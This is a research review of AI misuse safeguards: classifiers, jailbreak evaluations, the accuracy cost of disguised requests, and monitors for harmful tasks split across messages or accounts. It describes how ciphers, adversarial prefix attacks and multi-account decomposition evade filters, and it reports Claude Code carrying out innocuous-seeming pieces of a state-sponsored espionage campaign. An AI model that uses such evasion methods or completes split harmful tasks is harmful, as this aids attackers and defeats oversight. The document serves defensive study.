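Training was difficult because each label applies to an entire exchange. Suppose two of the bakery chatbot's replies begin with the same greeting, and one goes on to reveal the secret recipe. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the greeting, although the greeting is harmless in both. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each token t by

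wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at that token and the sum runs over all tokens s in the exchange. If three positions score −4, −4 and 2, the last one gets more than 99% of the weight. The probe can then give the greeting a low score without penalty and react when the recipe appears. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm. It should suit split requests, whose early fragments can look harmless, though the paper doesn't report results for split requests separately.

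On about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if the model had written part of a harmful answer by then. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

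In the production system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the outcome. The table compares the four systems, with cost shown relative to the separate filters.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
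| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is by far the clearest result. The last system's lower vulnerability rate is weak evidence that it is more robust, because 198,000 queries would have produced only about 1.7 vulnerabilities even at the cascade's rate.

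The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a trial on real traffic in December 2025. Anthropic compares it with 0.38% for the first published system, but the researchers' reconstruction of that older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the improvement therefore came before the exchange classifier. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it. None of these figures is strictly a false-positive rate, since some of the refused requests were presumably harmful.

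### Attacks that still got through

None of the paid participants found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage cascade. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. So if participants in a bounty programme find no universal jailbreak, that is limited evidence that none exists.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, later tested 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier for biology, using 25 harmful requests and three Claude models for each jailbreak. Most of the jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier, but some complex ciphers got past it in 52% to 92% of cases, so reading the request and answer together doesn't expose every encoding.

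An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past the classifier in 92% to 100% of cases. It searches for text that misleads the classifier when placed before an unchanged request. Exchange classification makes it harder to hide a request's subject, but this attack doesn't depend on hiding it. The attack is more like adding the words that made NemoGuard accept harmful prompts, though it is far more effective.

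Zhu and colleagues counted every exchange the classifier didn't block as getting past it. But if the model refused, or misread a cipher and wrote nonsense, the classifier would have been right to let the exchange through. The rates for ciphers may therefore include many failed attacks. This is less likely for the automated attack, because models still answered ordinary questions correctly when the misleading text came first.

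The companies' reports on newer models describe general improvements against jailbreaks, but give no separate rates for split or encoded requests. OpenAI added activation classifiers, a form of probe, to detect cyber abuse of GPT-5.6. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it retested Astra on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1.

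Anthropic also says that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber abilities, so the classifiers will still block some harmless or borderline uses. These classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5's classifiers detected cyber use, they passed the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A user whose harmless request was flagged might therefore still get a useful answer.

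### What the disguise costs the attacker

An attacker who gets past every filter may still receive a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using two attacks that fragment the request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Guessing would give about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over chance.

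Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax and define it as

tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the jailbreak

The two attacks on Claude Opus 4 had taxes of about 56% and 34% by this formula. Nikolić and colleagues count only the questions that the jailbroken model answers, so refusals aren't counted as a loss of ability.

To test jailbreaks on questions with known answers, researchers trained or instructed models to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, then used jailbreaks to make them answer. They also reworded school mathematics problems around harmful subjects so that a model's existing training would make it refuse. Across eight attacks, the relative drop in accuracy, called the "jailbreak tax", ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Attacks in which another model repeatedly rewrote the prompt tended to reduce accuracy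 the most, even though the researchers had told that model not to change the question itself. Attacks that bypassed refusals equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama 3.1 lost no less performance than smaller ones when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite pattern across five Claude models. Averaged over 28 jailbreaks and five biology benchmarks, the relative performance loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort.

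The choice of attacks probably explains part of the disagreement. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks used ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding, while none of the eight in the earlier study did. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might, which should lower the measured loss. But they counted unanswered questions as wrong, which should raise it.

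The loss was greater on tasks that needed more reasoning. It averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall. The loss also grew with the amount of text the jailbreak added. In a preliminary test of a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. These results suggest that disguising a request still reduces a model's performance on difficult tasks, even when the model can decode the request.

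Models may have more difficulty reasoning in disguised text than reading it. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, who found that models struggled to reason in ciphers they could translate accurately. If so, an output filter makes attacks harder because the attacker must disguise the answer as well as the request. With only an input filter, an attacker could split the request and let the model reason and reply in plain language.

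Developers can't rely on jailbreaks to make a model less capable, though. The automated attack that evaded Anthropic's classifier reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not assume such a loss when arguing that a model is safe, unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. Their tests used harmless biology questions and a single company's models.

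### How many refusals the guard adds

When a protected system refuses a request, either the filter or the model may be responsible. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. A blocked request never reaches the model, so no refusal can belong to both. The guard's share is

guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + model's refusals)

They placed WildGuard in front of two open models, InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B, and sent 100 harmful requests in each of two forms, a code-completion task and a formal logic problem. The last two columns of the table give the attack success rate without and with the guard.

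| Model and form | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share | Success without guard | Success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, code | 28 | 34 | 45% | 57% | 48% |
| InternVL3, logic | 30 | 44 | 41% | 39% | 25% |
| Pixtral, code | 28 | 35 | 44% | 60% | 44% |
| Pixtral, logic | 30 | 43 | 41% | 51% | 31% |

The guard produced fewer than half of the refusals, and even that share overstates its effect. On InternVL3 with code, it blocked 28 requests, but the number of harmful answers fell by only 9. Without the guard, the model would probably have refused most of the other 19 or given useless answers. Across the four rows, the drop in harmful answers was between a third and two thirds of the number of blocked requests. One of the four drops was small enough to be due to chance.

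WildGuard blocked almost the same number of requests in formal logic as in code, so formal logic hid them no better. Zhang and colleagues didn't test harmless requests in either form, so the format itself may have triggered some of the 28 to 30 blocks.

The researchers then gave WildGuard the original request while the model still received the encoded one. The guard blocked 98 of 100 requests, its share rose to 99%, and attack success fell to 1%. A real filter wouldn't receive the original request, because the attacker sends only the encoded version. The result shows roughly how much a perfect normaliser could help this guard. It also shows how a test can exaggerate a filter's value if researchers accidentally give the filter the plain request. Zhang and colleagues found that some published test programs store both versions side by side, which makes this mistake easy to make.

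WildGuard's share fell to zero when the request arrived as an image, because it reads only text and the text was a fixed placeholder. In a separate test with a third model, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as plain text and none of the same requests sent as images. A guard that could read images blocked 99 in both formats.

The difference can be hard to see in a system's overall refusal rate. When requests were sent as images to InternVL3, a system with the image-reading guard refused 100 of 100, and a system with a text-only guard refused 91. The image-reading guard was responsible for 99 of its system's refusals, and the text-only guard for none. If the model in the second system were replaced with one that refused less often, the text-only guard would not block the requests that the new model failed to refuse.

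An exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together, might still catch such a request once the model starts to answer in text. Zhang and colleagues tested only guards that read the input, so it is not yet known how much checking the answer would raise the refusal rate.

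## Requests spread over several messages

The filters described so far judge one request, sometimes along with its answer. A user can also split the task itself into several requests that each look harmless, then combine the answers. Suppose the bakery's filter protects the secret lemon cake recipe. On different days, a customer asks whether the cake contains almonds, how many lemons go into it, and how long it bakes. People with allergies or a new oven often ask such questions, but with enough answers the customer can put together the recipe.

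### Splitting a task instead of a phrase

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define this kind of attack formally. A user with a harmful goal h sends requests q₁ to qₖ such that

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h

qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

The symbol ⊨ means "is enough to achieve". All the requests together achieve the goal, and no single request does.

To detect a harmful request spread over several messages, a filter needs to store earlier requests and assess them together. A normaliser doesn't help, because each message is already a harmless question in plain language. An exchange classifier that checks only one request and its answer has a similar problem, since both are harmless.

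The definition requires only that no single request achieves the whole goal, so one request could still be harmful in a smaller way. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition, that a filter should allow each request when it sees that request alone. This difference affects how to interpret the two studies' results.

Attackers have already split up tasks to misuse Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they broke their operation into small tasks that seemed innocent, and Claude carried them out without being given the full context. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had tried to break into about 30 organisations. Brown,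 Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, note that Anthropic identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

### Monitors that remember the conversation

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) proposed a filter that uses a small language model to reread all the user's requests after each new one and estimate the probability that they serve a harmful goal. The filter stops the conversation once that probability passes a threshold. To test it, the researchers split harmful tasks for AI agents into steps that seemed harmless and had people check the results. According to a summary by Pramod and colleagues, a small model with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning in its prompt did better than reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost.

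Pramod and colleagues reran nine of these prompts on a newer model, Gemma 4 26B, using conversations built from the same split tasks. The AUROC for distinguishing harmful conversations from harmless ones ranged from 0.839 to 0.960. With false positives limited to 10%, five of the prompts detected between 92.7% and 94.9% of the harmful conversations. The other four, all of which contained worked examples, couldn't meet the limit because they gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of the harmless conversations. Two of those four met it on Qwen3.6 27B, so a prompt that works well on one model may need retesting on another.

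Chen and colleagues also found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the harmful goal harder to recognise. When Pramod and colleagues repeated the test, the effect was small: the share of harmful conversations caught on Gemma fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, and AUROC changed by at most 0.012. However, their test used fewer harmless requests. In the original design every second request was harmless, whereas Pramod and colleagues added a harmless request between consecutive parts of the task with a probability of one half. A task split into seven requests would therefore include about three harmless requests instead of seven.

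### Finding where the harm begins

The full benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts, of which about 3,400 concern split tasks. Gemma generated the agent's side of every conversation and simulated the results of the agent's actions. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations and checked whether each one raised a flag and, if so, when it first did.

A monitor's first flag counts only if it falls within a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and completes a theft of data at message 68. A first flag anywhere from message 25 to message 68 counts, but one at message 14 is too early because the draft has not yet harmed anyone. The median window is 10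 messages long.

The table gives results for four configurations on Gemma, with false positives limited to 10%.

| What the monitor judges | AUROC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, seen alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The overall intent of the conversation so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation so far | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
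| The agent's conduct, from quotes picked out of the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Memory clearly helped the monitors detect split tasks, but even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window only half the time. The last column is also optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test data. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, the figures for the three monitors with memory fell to 3.8%, 21.4% and 37.8%, while the monitor without memory stayed at 33.4%. Memory therefore gave little or no advantage in timing on this model.

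Nearly all the misplaced flags were early, and an early flag still prevents the harm. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the fraudulent email, which their definition deliberately excludes. Two more were correct, because the step was already harmful and the label had been placed too late. Only one was plainly a mistake. The monitor with the worst timing in the table also lost credit for flagging the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. Moving those flags to the agent's next message raised its score from 16.6% to 41.0%.

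The labels are uncertain too. A language model marked the message where each window opened, and a second model that labelled 40 of the transcripts marked the same message in 27 of them.

In the first row of the table, a monitor that saw one message at a time still reached an AUROC of 0.904, which suggests that many of the benchmark's conversations contain a step that looks harmful on its own. These conversations fit the formal definition, but they are easier to catch than a task in which every step looks harmless. The AUROC of about 0.95 for monitors with memory probably overstates how well they would do against such a task.

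### Memory across accounts

A user can also spread the requests over several accounts, which defeats a monitor that remembers only one conversation. Brown and colleagues built a filter that compares requests from everyone. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then converts the request and its context into an embedding, e, and looks for the most similar existing group:

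j* = argmaxⱼ ⟨e, cⱼ⟩

Here cⱼ is the average embedding of group j, and the brackets measure similarity. If no group is similar enough, the request starts a new one. When a group contains several moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reviews them together.

Brown and colleagues hid hacking exercises, split into parts, among ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their filter caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 1.47% of harmless conversations, while an ordinary monitor with the same false-positive rate caught 55%. With only 10 harmless conversations per harmful one, their filter caught 81.1% to 87.2% and the ordinary monitor 75.0%, at false-positive rates between 2% and 3%. A large service would have a ratio far above 100 to 1, so the detection rate there could be lower.

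The filter also caught attacks sooner. In one comparison, it reached a given detection level after 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the ordinary monitor. Grouping the requests also unexpectedly made repeated jailbreak attempts easier to catch, because people who try to jailbreak a model tend to reuse versions of the same prompt, even after switching accounts.

### What no filter can see

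Grouping similar requests doesn't reveal who receives the answers. If three new customers ask the bakery about almonds, lemons and baking time, they could be three strangers or one rival baker with three accounts. The bakery's records would be identical in both cases, so a filter that uses only those records must make the same decisions in both. Sun and colleagues prove this for any filter that sees the requests and account details but has no independent evidence of who shares answers. A better language model wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show who shares them.

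They then calculate how well the best possible filter could do. If it can't tell an attacker's request for a piece of a task from anyone else's, it can stop the task only by blocking some necessary piece for everybody. Let D be the number of harmless requests the filter would have to block to stop every task, choosing the cheapest piece each time, and B the number it can afford to block. If each user gets one attempt, the lowest possible attack success rate is

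max(0, 1 − B/D)

Sun and colleagues tested this on 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. D is 1,998, or 17.5% of the harmless requests. If the filter may block at most 1% of harmless requests, B is about 114, and 94% of attacks still succeed.

The filter works much better if harmless users are recognisable regulars and attackers always use new accounts. It can then stop every attack by blocking newcomers who ask for a critical piece, which blocks only 0.8% of harmless requests. But this advantage depends on attackers trying only once. To stop a persistent attacker, the filter has to block every attempt, so it also blocks harmless users who try again and reaches its limit on blocked harmless requests sooner. With that limit at 1%, the attack success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37%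 with two and 92% with sixteen.

Sun and colleagues gave one filter an exact list of which piece each request supplied, but this did not solve the problem either. When the filter shared one memory across all accounts, it stopped every attack but also blocked 22.3% of the harmless requests for the same pieces. When it kept a separate memory for each account, it blocked no harmless requests, but every attacker who used new accounts succeeded.

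The practical filters tested included versions of Chen and colleagues' monitor and Brown and colleagues' grouping system. Each was allowed to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. The best filter, based on Chen and colleagues' design, still let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the first attempt.

Brown and colleagues reported more encouraging results, but they tested with different harmless traffic. They used general coding and browsing conversations, in which few people would have wanted the same things as the attacker. Sun and colleagues deliberately included many who did. In a test on new kinds of task, they reduced these harmless requests to the number of attack requests. The monitor based on Chen and colleagues' design then cut attack success to 39.8% on the first attempt, though it rose to 84.2% by the fifth. How well memory works therefore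 depends heavily on how common the attacker's individual questions are among ordinary users, which neither study measured on a real service.

### A shared template in the harmless requests

Sun and colleagues also found a flaw in their test data. All 11,393 harmless requests began with the same 162-character passage, which appeared in none of the original attack requests. Several filters therefore seemed to separate harmless requests from attacks almost perfectly. A simple word-based filter had an AUROC of 0.9999, and the monitor based on Chen and colleagues' design scored 0.991. After Sun and colleagues deleted the introductory text that began with this passage, the scores fell to 0.489 and 0.533, about the level of guessing. The filters had been detecting where the requests came from, much as a guard model can learn that harmless training examples tend to be questions.

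In the main tests, Sun and colleagues rotated which request for each piece served as the attacker's. Most of the "attack" requests therefore carried the same passage as the harmless ones, so the passage didn't reveal the attacker.

However, it may have weakened the filters. Four of them, including the two based on earlier studies, relied on a small language model (2 billion parameters) that read only the first 400 characters of each request. In 2,488 of the 2,491 harmless test requests, those characters ended before the request itself began. Filters using a larger model that read whole requests might do better. The proof and the tests with exact knowledge don't have this weakness because they don't depend on a model reading the text.

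### The costs of longer memory

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every message does much more work than one that reads each message once. If a conversation has N messages of equal length, the total reading grows from N to

1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each message processes 465 message-lengths of text over 30 messages, instead of 30. The difference is smaller if the monitor checks only the agent's messages, or if it stores its processing of earlier text, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Asking the monitor to reason step by step also adds a lot of computation and doesn't always help. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, the monitor wrote 38 to 113 times as much text when it reasoned this way, while accuracy rose slightly on Gemma and fell slightly on Qwen3.6.

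Remembering requests across accounts can take less computation than this suggests, because the filter compares each request with a limited number of groups instead of every earlier conversation. Brown and colleagues' system added almost no delay for about 99% of requests, and the rest waited while a second model reviewed the group.

False positives are a more serious obstacle. A 10% limit would allow 100,000 wrongly flagged conversations per million, and even Brown and colleagues' 1.47% would mean 14,700. Anthropic's latest classifier system refuses about 500 exchanges per million, although it covers a narrower range of harms and a different kind of traffic. Raising the threshold can't always meet a stricter limit. When Pramod and colleagues lowered their limit to 2%, at least two of their three main configurations on Gemma had no usable threshold for split tasks, because too many harmless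 conversations had the highest possible score.

Storing more messages can also add false positives. An early version of Brown and colleagues' filter kept ambiguous messages for too long, and these built up until harmless groups looked suspicious. The researchers then removed duplicates and passed only the most suspicious messages to the reviewing model.

Monitors with memory also flag conversations in which the agent has already declined to help. Pramod and colleagues ended some harmful conversations with a refusal at the first harmful step. The monitor that judged overall intent flagged 82% to 99% of these conversations on nine of the ten models they tried, and usually rated the refusal itself as highly suspicious. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% on most models. A company might still want to know about these conversations because the user wanted something harmful,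 but each flag takes up a reviewer's time without preventing anything.

None of these studies measured the loss of privacy. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism, and a memory that covers every account extends that surveillance considerably. The company has to keep people's messages for at least as long as an attacker might wait between requests. It may also show one customer's messages to a reviewing model because a stranger asked something similar.

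Sun and colleagues suggest giving the filter better evidence of who is behind each account, or making it harder to create new accounts and repeat attempts. A company could require proof of identity or payment, or limit how many requests a new account can send. These measures would address the gap their proof identifies, but they would also burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous or can't afford to pay. Credentials that confirm someone is a distinct person without revealing a name might reduce the loss of privacy, but Sun and colleagues only mention privacy-preserving credentials as a possibility and didn't test them.
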